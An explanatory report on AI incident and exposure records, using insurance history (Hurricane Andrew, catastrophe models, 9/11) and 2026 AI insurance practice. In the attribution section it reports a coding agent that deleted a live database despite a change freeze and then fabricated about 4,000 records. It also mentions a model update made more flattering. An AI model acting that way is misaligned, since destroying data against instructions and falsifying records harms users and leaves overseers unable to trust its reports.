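# Building AI Incident and Exposure Data Systems Before a Major Disaster

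## What insurers record, and what the AI equivalents are

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as when a chatbot invents a refund policy or a coding agent deletes a company's database. Incident data are records of these events. Exposure data describe what could be harmed, or could cause harm, before any incident occurs. For AI, that means a record of which systems are in use, who runs them, and how heavily they are used.

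Insurers have kept both kinds of record for centuries because they cannot price risk soundly without them, but they have tended to improve their records late. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 pushed them towards catastrophe models, which simulate storms and estimate the damage to a list of insured buildings. AI record-keeping is at an earlier stage, but it too must include some records made before a disaster if anyone is to price the risk beforehand and explain the event afterwards. Insurers' methods are a good guide to which records to keep.

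### How an insurer prices a risk

An insurer starts from the amount it expects to pay out in a year:

expected loss = exposure × frequency × average severity

Exposure here is the quantity at risk, frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and average severity is the mean cost of a loss. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 similar houses, one house in 200 has a fire each year, and a fire costs $60,000 on average. The insurer should expect 50 fires and $3 million in claims a year, or $300 a house. It charges more than $300 because it must also pay staff and hold capital against a bad year.

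*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. The formula now counts usage instead of houses. If a firm's customer-service agent handles 2 million conversations a year, one conversation in 100,000 leads to a claim, and each claim costs $15,000, the expected annual loss is $300,000. Trout and colleagues then multiply this loss by factors for the system's design, the sector and the danger of many simultaneous losses, and divide by one minus the profit margin. If the factors multiply to 1.2 and the margin is 10%, the premium is $400,000.

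Insurers usually judge a firm's exposure by its revenue or headcount. Both can stay the same while the number of AI conversations triples, tripling the expected loss. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to measure usage directly, by the number of calls to a model or the amount of text it processes.

Frequency is harder to estimate. Insurers normally use past claims, but AI has few of them. Trout and colleagues also expect claims history to go out of date quickly, since the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. They would instead run trials under normal conditions to estimate how often a system fails, and attack it deliberately to find out how badly. Nuclear insurers also had almost no losses to price from. By Trout and colleagues' account, those insurers put serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be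 the right order of magnitude, while a government estimate of one in 20,000 was far off. But nuclear insurers knew how many reactors there were, whereas testing an AI agent can provide an estimate of how often it fails per task, but not how many tasks it performs or for whom.

### Why accumulation defeats pooling

The calculation for the houses works because the fires are independent. With 10,000 houses, the number of fires has a standard deviation of about 7, so in almost every year it falls between 29 and 71. If the insurer doubles the number of houses, the expected number of fires doubles to 100, but the standard deviation rises only to about 10. The swings therefore get smaller relative to the premiums, an effect known as pooling.

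If all 10,000 houses are instead in one forest, each still has a one-in-200 chance of burning in a given year, but they burn together or not at all. The expected annual loss is still $3 million. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but in a year with a fire it pays $600 million, or 200 years of expected losses. Insuring another 10,000 houses in the same forest would double the loss from a fire without making the insurer any safer.

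Accumulation is the name for this: many separate exposures that one event can hit at once. A little algebra shows how stubborn it is. Let each of *N* policies have a loss with variance σ², and let every pair of losses have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss per policy is then

σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ²

The left-hand term shrinks as the insurer adds policies, but the right-hand term does not depend on *N*, so it sets a floor that growth cannot remove. The insurer has to hold capital against it, buy reinsurance, limit its cover or find out which of its policies are exposed to the same forest.

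For AI, shared suppliers are the most likely reason that one event would cause losses at many insured firms. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the market for business access to foundation models, the large general models on which other firms build products. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the underlying computing. A change at one supplier can reach every customer at once, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and withdrew the update a week later. An appeal ruling that widens liability for AI errors would also raise expected losses at many insured firms, even if they had no supplier in common.

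The danger may still be modest. Many application developers keep a second provider on standby, and providers run several model families with different weaknesses and patch quickly. Trout and colleagues judge the accumulation risk from AI to be low for now, or manageable by excluding it from cover. But the 80% figure is weak evidence either way, because it is only a market share. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks the share of deployed agents that rely on those three providers, and an insurer can't learn from any market-wide share which of its own policyholders would fail together.

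### Three kinds of record

Pricing needs exposure data and loss data. Explaining a particular event needs something more detailed, a record of what the system did.

| Record | Example from insurance | AI counterpart | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure data | Address, construction and value of each insured building | Deployment register; usage telemetry | Sizing what one event could hit; supplying the denominator for a rate |
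| Loss data | Claims file with date, cause and cost | Incident database | Estimating frequency and severity |
| Activity log | Data recorder in an aircraft or vehicle | Stored inputs, outputs and actions of an AI system | Reconstructing one event |

A deployment register lists AI systems in use, with who runs them, for what purpose and on which model. Usage telemetry automatically measures how much a system is used, by whom and for what. Together they are the equivalent of an insurer's property schedule, but they go out of date much faster. A house's building materials rarely change during a policy, while a firm can move its agent to another model partway through without telling anyone.

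On the loss side, Trout and colleagues say a full incident record would include a plain summary, the type of system with its underlying model and version, the setting, the kind of harm, the estimated cost, the parties involved, the root cause, any forensic evidence, and the dates and places. They note that public databases rarely if ever include the cost in money. Without it, a database can help estimate frequency but not severity. Some incidents never reach any database because nobody notices them, since a failing agent often keeps producing wrong answers that look right instead of crashing.

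### What a count of reports can show

Every incident database counts reports, and a report is the end of a chain:

reports = use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

If AI systems perform 100 million tasks in a year, with two incidents per million tasks and one incident in ten reported, there will be 200 incidents and 20 reports. If there are 40 reports the next year, people may have used AI twice as much, or the incident rate per task may have doubled. Alternatively, a new law or a run of newspaper stories may have raised the reported share from 10% to 20% while nothing else changed. These explanations call for quite different responses, but the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

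An analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer that employs Trout, shows how much adjusting for usage changes the incident trend. The insurer combined public incident databases, company disclosures and litigation records into an incident index, and message counts, spending and text volumes into a usage index. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by about 100% a year, or fourfold overall, and the usage index by about 350% a year, or about twentyfold. Incidents relative to usage therefore fell by roughly 80%.

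Reports per unit of use equal incidents per unit of use multiplied by the share of incidents that are reported. If that share stayed constant, incidents per unit of use also fell by 80%. If the share halved, because minor errors stopped being news, incidents per unit of use fell by about 60%. If it dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, they did not fall at all. The share may equally have risen, in which case they fell by more than 80%. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and the index mixes very different kinds of harm. The ratio also leaves out severity, which Trout and colleagues think is rising among the worst cases, from an airline's refund in 2022 to lawsuits by 2025 over deaths and over lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

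Lawsuit counts also need to be adjusted for use. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% on the year before. If use grew 350% in that year too, suits per unit of use fell by nearly half. This drop offers little reassurance because people sue months or years after the harm, so the 2025 suits partly reflect earlier years, when use was much lower.

### The questions inside attribution

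Attribution means establishing which system acted, who was responsible for it and what caused the harm. Each of these questions needs a different record, and so does the question of who else is exposed.

A record that identifies the system has to include the model version, since a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing the product's name. An activity log can record the version if someone designed it to.

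An incident record should identify the deployer, which is whoever puts a developer's model to use in a product or organisation. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline did not offer, the deployer was obvious because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. An agent found on a stranger's server doesn't show who deployed it, so somebody has to connect it to an account or an entry in a register.

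*What cause?* The Air Canada customer won without anyone having to settle why the chatbot erred, but an insurer may need to know. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start in the underlying model, because those losses accumulate. To apply such an exclusion, a claims adjuster must separate a fault in the model from a mistake in the deployer's configuration, which they say is often impossible without proper logs. Nobody can map a generative model's output to specific parameters, as Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) point out in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. But for a claim it is usually enough to place the fault in a layer: the model, the instructions around it, a connected tool, the data, or an attacker's input.

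The agent also must not be able to change or delete the log. Trout and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records. An investigator who relied on the data the agent left would have started from false evidence.

*Who else is exposed?* Even a perfect log from the victim cannot show this. The log can identify the faulty component, but someone must then search exposure data to find who else runs it. Attribution therefore helps insurers and regulators trace accumulation, because once the first cause is confirmed, they can look for others exposed to it.

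### AI insurance in 2026

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that don't mention AI. This is called silent cover, meaning that the policy neither names nor excludes the risk and nobody has priced it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), a legal commentary, finds silent cover in professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and directors' insurance. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. In a 2025 survey by Jia and colleagues of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their insurance already covered generative AI.

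Whether it does may depend on how a lawyer describes the loss. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the problem with silent cyber cover, an earlier dispute over whether ordinary policies covered computer-related losses, and think AI is often harder. AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or part of the background, and each description points to a different policy.

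Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, the Verisk business that drafts standard policy forms in the United States, filed endorsements effective January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed their own exclusions. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites an April 2026 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Approval gives an insurer the option to exclude AI at the next renewal, so the percentage doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

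Explicit AI cover also exists, but CSIS puts its limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. An insurer that sells this cover learns from each claim. Excluding AI ends an insurer's silent exposure but also removes a source of loss data, because the insurer has little reason to investigate losses it does not cover.

Insurers know little about their AI exposures today. The Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for firms that underwrite at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members in mid-2025 and published the results in January 2026 as *Understanding AI Exposures*. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The association reports that many respondents found the questions hard because insurers collect little data on AI use when they write a policy and lack claims data on AI's part in losses. Even so, 82% of responses rated policyholders' risk management as adequate,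 at least to prevent a severe loss. That rating may be correct, but the association describes these answers as opinion, and no scenario it analysed drew more than 19 responses.

Jia and colleagues ask whether generative AI is insurable at all. They apply nine criteria that go back to the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner. Five are actuarial: randomness of losses, maximum possible loss, average loss amount, loss frequency and information asymmetry (how much more the customer knows than the insurer). Two concern the market (affordable premiums and acceptable limits), and two concern society (public policy and the law). In their assessment, the main problems are maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. They mark a criterion red if it violates insurability under traditional models, and all the red criteria are actuarial. They call the ratings subjective and open to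 debate.

CSIS reports this verdict differently. It lists the three outright failures as maximum possible loss, information asymmetry and loss *frequency*, whereas Jia and colleagues list average loss instead of frequency. It also counts the criteria under strain as five in one place and six in another. Jia and colleagues do say that sparse data make frequency hard to estimate, but they expect enough losses in the medium term to fix that. The difference matters for deciding what to build, because an incident database can fix a shortage of frequency data but mostly can't solve the three problems Jia and colleagues identify. It can measure the average loss but not reduce it, and insurers need exposure data to learn how large a common failure could be or what their customers are really running.

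## Hurricane Andrew and the move to location data

When Hurricane Andrew hit the coast south of Miami on 24 August 1992, most insurers knew how much premium they collected in Florida but not how much property they covered in the storm's path. Andrew cost them $15.5 billion, about twice what the industry had thought the worst hurricane could cost. Over the following years, reinsurers, rating agencies and the state of Florida pushed insurers to record the location of each building they covered, and computer models that few people had trusted became the normal way to estimate the cost of a catastrophe.

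### What insurers knew before the storm

Insurers had once kept better records of location. After great fires in Boston, Chicago and Philadelphia in the 1800s, underwriters stuck a pin in a map for each building they insured and limited how much they covered in any one block or town. They did the same for wind damage when they began to cover it in the 1930s. Companies dropped the maps in the 1960s to save money, according to *Measuring and Managing Catastrophe Risk*, a paper the actuaries Kozlowski and Mathewson wrote a few years after Andrew. Damaging hurricanes were scarce at the time, so dropping the maps seemed to do no harm.

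Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had even less data. They asked clients only for premiums by state and line of business, according to the trade publication PropertyCasualty360. Todd Billeter, who underwrote property reinsurance in 1992, recalls in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that county figures would have been "crazy granular". Reinsurers estimated a client's loss from a storm by its market share, assuming that an insurer with 3% of the premiums would have 3% of the loss. Another common method was to add up the policy limits in an area and multiply the total by a percentage that seemed reasonable. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* (2001) describes this as a subjective estimate, still in use for perils that had not been modelled.

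Past losses were a poor guide because recent years had been calm. Florida had gone 17 years without a major hurricane (AIR Worldwide, 2017). Meanwhile, the value of insured coastal property in the state grew from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993, according to *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998). In terms of the expected-loss formula, exposure was rising rapidly while frequency looked close to zero based on insurers' own claims.

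Calm years can also make the problem worse. Clark (1986) warned in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* that when a dangerous area has gone a while without a catastrophe, insurers start to compete for business there. Prices fall until they include nothing for catastrophes, and the insurers have no fund to draw on when one happens.

### The warnings

The industry had already imagined a much larger loss. In 1986 its research body published *Catastrophic Losses*, which examined how insurers and reinsurers would divide the losses from two hypothetical hurricanes, each costing insurers $7 billion. According to the body's list of *Research Publications*, the study also collected actual hurricane losses for 1983 and 1985, which led to a substantial upward revision of earlier estimates, so insurers evidently weren't sure what even recent storms had cost.

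Two such hurricanes would have cost $14 billion, close to Andrew's eventual total, but people seem to have remembered the $7 billion figure for one. In Insurance & Technology's *Catastrophe Modelers Credit Hurricane Andrew with Jump-Starting Business*, Karen Clark recalls that people "somehow" came to believe $7 billion was the maximum. She doesn't say where they got the number. If it came from the study, people had treated a scenario designed to test the system as the largest loss to expect.

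Clark had worked on the problem at the insurer Commercial Union, which wanted to manage its hurricane risk. Her 1986 paper estimated that a repeat of the 1938 hurricane in New York and New England could cost insurers more than $10 billion. In 1987 she founded Applied Insurance Research, or AIR, to sell a hurricane model, and by 1992 it had about 30 clients, mostly reinsurers in London. Churney and Ma (2012), both of AIR, say that the model's simulated storms included Florida hurricanes costing insurers more than $40 billion. Clark told Business Insurance in 2017 that the model's figures reached $60 billion, and that even companies using it "really didn't believe the numbers".

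Hurricane Hugo struck South Carolina in 1989 and cost insurers about $4 billion, then a record for a hurricane. But its strongest winds missed Charleston and came ashore well to the north, on a thinly populated stretch of coast. Clark argued in PropertyCasualty360 in 2016 that Hugo made insurers more complacent, because they thought they had seen a severe hurricane hit a city and it had cost only $4 billion.

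### The estimate, the loss and the failures

Within hours of Andrew's landfall, AIR ran the storm through its model and faxed its clients a loss estimate of up to $13 billion. In Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022), Clark recalls that one client bet her £5 the loss would stay under $6 billion. She says AIR's own staff were questioning the figure too. By her later accounts, the industry took six to nine months to accept the size of the loss.

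The final figure was $15.5 billion, about $15 billion of it in Florida. AIR's estimate was about a sixth too low, but the industry's early projections had been in the mid-single-digit billions, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). The storm was not a worst case, because it crossed the coast about 20 miles south of downtown Miami. Clark wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (November 1992) that Andrew was neither a freak nor the "Big One".

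Florida's insurance department counted 280,000 homeowners' claims worth $9.8 billion, or about $35,000 each. Lecomte and Gahagan name nine insurers that failed as a direct result of the storm. Eight were Florida companies with surpluses (assets minus liabilities) of between $1.4 million and $4.4 million. Once its reinsurance ran out, a company with a $2 million surplus could pay only 57 average claims. The nine had about $43 million of surplus between them and left more than $400 million in claims unpaid.

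Published counts of the failures differ because they cover different periods and causes. In early December 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida's Insurance Net Needs Help After Storm* reported six bankrupt insurers and a seventh that had just failed. Lecomte and Gahagan count nine, plus American Property and Casualty, which failed because it had to contribute to the state fund that pays the claims of bankrupt insurers. AIR counts 11, and Churney and Ma say only that Andrew "contributed" to those failures. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, counts at least 16 failures during 1992 and 1993, a period long enough to include companies that collapsed well after the storm. PropertyCasualty360 also mentions "technical insolvencies", subsidiaries that survived because a parent company paid their claims.

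Lecomte and Gahagan's count of nine failed insurers is the easiest to check because they name every company. They also show that missing data was only part of the problem. The failed insurers had generally had poor results in the year or two before Andrew, and six of the nine were relatively new.

### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model starts from simulated storms, so it does not depend on an insurer's past claims. Clark's 1986 paper describes the hurricane version, and in Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) she says the basic structure has not changed.

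Clark simulated hurricanes using weather records from 1900 to 1985, when 113 hurricanes came ashore in the United States, or about 1.3 a year. For each simulated year, the program draws the number of hurricanes from a distribution fitted to those records, then draws each storm's landfall point, central pressure, width, forward speed and direction. Weather records are more useful than old claims because the number of houses on the coast affects claims but not a storm's air pressure. Clark had to assume that hurricanes behave much the same from decade to decade.

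*Local intensity.* The program moves each storm along its track and calculates the highest wind speed in each ZIP code. Winds weaken with distance from the storm's band of strongest winds and with time over land.

*Damage.* Engineering studies relate wind speed to the share of a building's value that the wind destroys, and the program adjusts this for the type of building. In simplified form, Kozlowski and Mathewson's equation is

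damage = insured value × damage percentage

where the percentage depends on wind speed, construction, age, number of storeys and whether the policy covers the building or its contents.

*Policy terms.* The insurer does not pay for all the damage. Leaving aside reinsurance and the cost of handling claims, its loss on each policy is

insured loss = the smaller of (damage − deductible) and the policy limit

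or zero if the damage is less than the deductible. Averages can mislead here. Suppose a storm does 15% damage on average to seven houses worth $100,000 each, but six of them lose $5,000 and one loses $75,000. A reinsurer that pays the part of any loss above $50,000 owes $25,000. A model that gave every house the average loss of $15,000 would put the reinsurer's bill at zero.

*Loss distribution.* The program adds up the losses on every policy for each storm and each year. In Clark's 2,000 simulated years, a hypothetical insurer insuring $7.2 billion of property lost an average of $9 million a year, but it lost more than $45 million in one year in 20 and more than $118 million in one year in 100. Insurers call a figure such as the $118 million a probable maximum loss. The name is misleading, because losses were higher in 20 of the 2,000 simulated years.

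The first step needs nothing from the insurer, but the others depend on its records.

| Step | Exposure data it needs | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated events | None | – |
| Local intensity | Location of each building | The model applies the wrong wind speed |
| Damage | Replacement value, construction, age, storeys, type of cover | A mobile home may appear as sturdy as a concrete block |
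| Policy terms | Deductible, limit, reinsurance | The model gives total damage instead of the insurer's share |
| Loss distribution | Every policy in force | Accumulation stays hidden |

### Two insurers with the same premiums

Two hypothetical insurers each cover 10,000 homes in the same state, all worth $100,000. Each collects annual premiums of $500 per home, or $5 million in total. One has 9,000 of its homes in a single coastal county, while the other has 1,000 there. A storm destroys 20% of the insured value in that county and does no damage elsewhere.

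The concentrated insurer has $900 million of property in the county and loses $180 million, or 36 years of premiums. The other has $100 million there and loses $20 million, or four years of premiums.

A reinsurer that had only statewide premium totals could not have told these insurers apart. Even if it had known that the storm would cost them $200 million in total, it would have expected a $100 million loss from each because their market shares were equal. That estimate would have been far too low for one insurer and five times the actual loss for the other.

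This is roughly what happened in Andrew. Kozlowski and Mathewson plotted each insurer's statewide market share against its share of the homeowners' losses and found very little correlation.

County data would have solved the problem in the example, but homes can also be concentrated in the riskier parts of a county. Suppose the 20% loss rate is an average of 40% near the beach and 5% inland. An insurer with 9,000 homes in the county would lose $360 million if all of them were near the beach and $45 million if all were inland. To know where its homes are, the insurer needs at least a postcode for each one.

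### From county to coordinates

Reinsurers had the most direct power to demand better data because insurers could not easily do without them. After Andrew, reinsurers raised prices and sold less cover. The shortage soon reached policyholders. Business Insurance reported in 2022 that Miami-Dade's public schools had paid $770,000 for $150 million of property insurance from two insurers before the storm. Afterward, the district needed 26 insurers, and its premium was $7.5 million.

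In late 1993 the more technical reinsurers began asking for exposure by county. Clark told Business Insurance that county totals were all insurers could provide right after Andrew. Data by five-digit ZIP code followed a few years later, and by 2017 most US insurers could supply geocoded data, meaning the latitude and longitude of each building.

Kozlowski and Mathewson write that most insurers already held ZIP codes in the mid-1990s, which seems to contradict Clark. Insurers probably had ZIP codes in their policy files but could not send reinsurers a usable list. Kozlowski and Mathewson found that many companies struggled to extract their data, that ZIP codes often conflicted with the recorded county, and that totals did not match the companies' own reports. Insurers had designed their databases for billing, rate filings and statistics.

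Many insurers recorded a policy's billing address instead of the insured building's location. This was usually a moderate problem for family homes, but a company with warehouses across the state might appear as one huge risk at its head office. An AI record could easily repeat the mistake by listing the firm that pays for access to a model instead of the firms that operate the products it runs in.

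Rating agencies also put pressure on insurers, which can lose customers after a downgrade. After Andrew, the agencies, policymakers and boards of directors wanted evidence that insurers could survive a large storm. According to Churney and Ma, the agencies required insurers to report estimated catastrophe losses. Insurers could hardly produce credible estimates without knowing the locations of the properties they insured.

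Florida went further and built the data into its rules. In November 1993 the legislature created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses insurers for part of their losses after a major hurricane. Insurers pay into it according to their exposure, at rates that depend on type of cover, ZIP code group, construction and deductible. The fund can't calculate what an insurer owes until someone has recorded all four.

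Two years later the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, an expert panel that decides which hurricane models are reliable enough for setting home insurance rates. The commission adopted its first standards in June 1996 and accepted AIR's model under them. Its current rules, in the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025), require a model to be able to calculate losses from exposures recorded by latitude and longitude.

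The commission also tests models on identical data. In one exercise, every modelling company runs the same hypothetical hurricane over 96 ZIP codes, each containing a wood-frame house, a masonry house, a manufactured home and a concrete apartment block. In another, each company must show how much features such as roof straps, shutters or heavier nails reduce damage at five wind speeds. To protect the companies' trade secrets, the commission discusses them in closed meetings, but it votes on each model in public.

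Insurers' records support a public hurricane model as well as commercial ones. The Florida Statutes provide for the public model, which draws on loss data and the associated exposure data. Kozlowski and Mathewson had wanted insurers to pool detailed losses so that engineers could improve their damage estimates. Losses alone would not be enough, because engineers also need to know about the houses that were not damaged.

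Better information also hurt policyholders. By early 1993, 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies in Florida. Lecomte and Gahagan list new results from catastrophe models among the reasons, alongside expensive reinsurance and depleted funds. The state restricted cancellations and set up an insurer of last resort, which had 937,000 residential policies by September 1996. Insurers can also withdraw without good data, since those now excluding AI know far less about their exposure than the Florida insurers did.

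The state insurer's later history shows why counting policies is not enough to measure exposure. By February 1998 private companies had taken over many of its policies, and the number remaining had fallen by 60% to about 372,000. But its estimated loss from a one-in-100-year hurricane had fallen by only 43%, from $4.8 billion to $2.75 billion. About 73% of the remaining policies were in three neighbouring counties in south Florida, so the insurer probably still covered many homes that a single storm could hit at once.

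### Trusting the models too much

Some doubts about catastrophe models date back to the first models. In 1986 Clark admitted that nobody could check a predicted loss distribution directly, because there was no real distribution to compare it with. Modellers could test only parts of a model, such as whether its simulated storms resembled real ones. Kozlowski and Mathewson thought models were better at comparing risks than at predicting the cost of a single storm, and advised actuaries to use more than one model.

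Insurers relied on models for more decisions as their use became routine. Clark told Insurance & Technology in 2012 that companies had begun using them to judge individual policies, where the uncertainty is "multiple hundreds of percent". A new version of a model could change an insurer's good risks into bad ones. She blamed the habit of basing so many decisions on a few numbers, not the models themselves. Ten years later she said that reinsurers had arguably relied on models too heavily, and that they had grown sceptical and were multiplying the results by crude adjustment factors.

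Clark's most detailed criticism, in PropertyCasualty360 in 2016, concerns the one-in-100-year loss, which models generally put at around $40 billion for Texas. She calculated that a hurricane of one-in-100-year strength could cost insurers more than $150 billion if it made landfall in the wrong place near Houston or Galveston. Both figures can be right, because most of the Texas coast is thinly populated and the chance of such a strong storm also hitting the worst spot is well below 1% a year. It is a mistake to read $40 billion as the most that a 100-year storm could cost. Clark's new firm sells the method she recommends for avoiding this mistake, but the distinction between a 100-year loss and a 100-year storm holds regardless.

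Florida law adds to insurers' reliance on models. Under the Florida Statutes, an insurer filing for new rates must use methods or models that the commission has found reliable and may not adjust them. This stops a company from tweaking a model until it justifies a higher price, but also from correcting a weakness in the model that it has found through its own claims data. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Catastrophe Reporting Form* (2026) does at least ask insurers which model and version they used for their financial projections after a hurricane.

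Later storms only partly support the charge that insurers trusted models too much. In 2005 hurricanes caused $24.7 billion of insured property losses in Louisiana, $3 billion more than all the property premiums insurers had charged there from 1982 to 2004, according to Claims Journal (2006). Yet Churney and Ma report that only three very small Florida insurers failed after the 2004 and 2005 seasons, none of them because of Hurricane Katrina, and they credit the models in part. AIR has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and since Andrew insurers had also gained higher deductibles, new reinsurers in Bermuda and Florida's catastrophe fund. Still, the low number of failures suggests that any excessive trust in models was not ruinous.

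Andrew did most of its damage by wind, but storm surge and flooding dominated the losses from Katrina. A model could meet every Florida hurricane standard without estimating those flood losses. The standards exclude direct flood losses because ordinary home insurance in Florida covers wind, while a separate programme has traditionally covered floods. The commission did not adopt flood standards until 2017.

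The assumption that storms behave as they always have is also becoming less reliable. Clark wrote in 2022 that history since 1900 had been a reasonable guide until recently, but that warming had made hurricanes stronger. Her firm estimated that insured losses were 11% higher than they would have been if temperatures had stayed constant.

Modellers can disagree widely even about the same storm. If Andrew followed the same track today, the modelling firms RMS and Verisk estimate that it would cost insurers roughly $100 billion, while Clark's firm estimates $70 billion, Insurance Journal reported in August 2026. All three firms start from the same hurricane, so differing estimates of how often such hurricanes occur cannot explain the gap. The difference must come from later steps, such as estimating the wind at each location, the value of the property or the damage. The article's writer, who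 began his career at RMS in 1998, still sees insurers enter out-of-date property values and the wrong construction class for buildings.

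## The September 11 attacks and losses concentrated in one place

After Hurricane Andrew, property insurers learned to record where each building stood. They rarely recorded how many people worked inside, and almost none checked which other kinds of policy would pay if the building fell. On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center in New York, and killed about 3,000 people. The attacks led to claims on property, life, aviation, liability and workers' compensation policies at once, and insurers had charged almost nothing for the risk.

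### One event, many kinds of policy

The insured loss was about $40.2 billion, according to an August 2002 estimate by Robert Hartwig, in *September 11, 2001*, a review he wrote as chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute. The trade magazine Canadian Underwriter published the institute's split of the total:

| Type of insurance | Estimated loss | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption (income lost while a firm cannot operate) | $11 billion | 27% |
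| Liability, other than aviation | $10 billion | 25% |
| Other property, including vehicles | $6 billion | 15% |
| The two towers | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Aviation liability | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Life | $2.7 billion | 7% |
| Workers' compensation (injury or death at work) | $2 billion | 5% |
| Everything else, including cancelled events | $1.5 billion | 4% |

The towers made up less than a tenth of the loss. The industry's official estimate, $20.3 billion, was low because it included only property damage and business interruption.

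The Insurance Information Institute later lowered its total to about $32.5 billion. Most of the drop seems to come from liability, which consultants in 2002 had estimated at anywhere from $5 billion to $20 billion. By 2014 the institute put liability at 12% of the total, or about $4 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The whole loss was about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds of it.

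Reinsurance spread the cost of the attacks so widely that few companies failed. By July 2002, 119 insurers and reinsurers had announced losses, but no primary insurer had collapsed and only one reinsurer had. Hurricane Andrew had cost far less but bankrupted at least nine insurers, most of them small Florida companies.

Insurers also had to decide whether the attacks counted as war, which nearly all commercial policies excluded. President Bush was calling them acts of war. Hartwig reports that some insurers were tempted to invoke the exclusion but concluded that courts would not accept the argument. A separate lawsuit was about whether two planes hitting two towers counted as one event or two. Two events would double the payout on the towers' insurance.

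### Why nobody had added up the building

In 2001, insurance policies still covered terrorism silently, neither naming nor excluding it, even though insurers had paid $510 million after the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center.

At a Society of Actuaries panel in May 2003, recorded in *Managing Risk Concentration in the Post-9/11 Environment* (2003), life reinsurers said that before the attacks they had tracked exposure no more finely than by state. Requests for the addresses where insured people worked "got laughed off". A reinsurer might offer $100 million of cover, keep $1 million and pass the rest to other reinsurers, so it had little reason to care where the insured people were. Agents also wrote business on reinsurers' behalf, and two agents could each commit the same reinsurer to $50 million of cover for the same event without the reinsurer knowing that it might owe $100 million.

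Insurers were also organised by type of policy. Lloyd's had not imagined that major claims on aviation and fine art policies could come at the same time as property claims. After the attacks, insurers rushed to find out how many of their customers had been in the towers or on the planes.

Prices reflected this confidence. At a second Society of Actuaries panel, in June 2003, a regional life insurer said it had paid about $47,000 a year before the attacks for $100 million of catastrophe cover. At that price, a reinsurer would need more than 2,000 years of premiums to fund one full payout. After the attacks, the insurer received two offers that excluded terrorism, one for $45 million of cover and one for $25 million, each costing more than $360,000. Cover of $24 million that included terrorism cost $1.3 million, about 115 times the old price per dollar of cover.

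### Insurers withdraw and Congress steps in

Nearly all reinsurers excluded terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal. Primary insurers then wanted to exclude it too. The Insurance Services Office, which has since drafted the AI exclusions, wrote the standard wording, and 45 states had approved it by August 2002. The other five, including New York and California, accounted for about 36% of commercial premiums.

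Workers' compensation was different because no state allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from it. An insurer worried about a crowded office tower could only charge more, if regulators agreed, or turn the employer away.

The government helped airlines first. Within two weeks it had promised them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also agreed to reimburse increases in their insurance premiums and to pay terrorism losses above $100 million for the next 180 days.

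Builders and property owners waited longer. In May 2002 the American Academy of Actuaries (2002) reported that the lack of terrorism insurance was beginning to hurt real estate and construction. Congress cited the same problem as a reason for passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act later that year, but wrote only that the shortage "could" hamper building projects.

The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial insurance, though customers can decline it. In return, the government shares the largest losses. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines. The government pays 80% of anything above that, provided the industry's losses for the year exceed $200 million. Combined payments by insurers and the government stop at $100 billion. The government pays nothing until the Treasury Secretary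 certifies that someone carried out the attack to coerce the public or the government, which requires officials to determine who acted and why.

### Counting people at work

Workers' compensation insurers needed new data most urgently, since they could not exclude the risk or cap what they paid. They began asking employers where their staff worked and when. Business Insurance (2014) reported that insurers were by then estimating a client's exposure hour by hour, and that brokers advised employers to list every building on a campus. Insurers also added up workers across all the employers they covered in an area, according to the National Law Review, because modest-sized clients in neighbouring towers could together produce a large loss.

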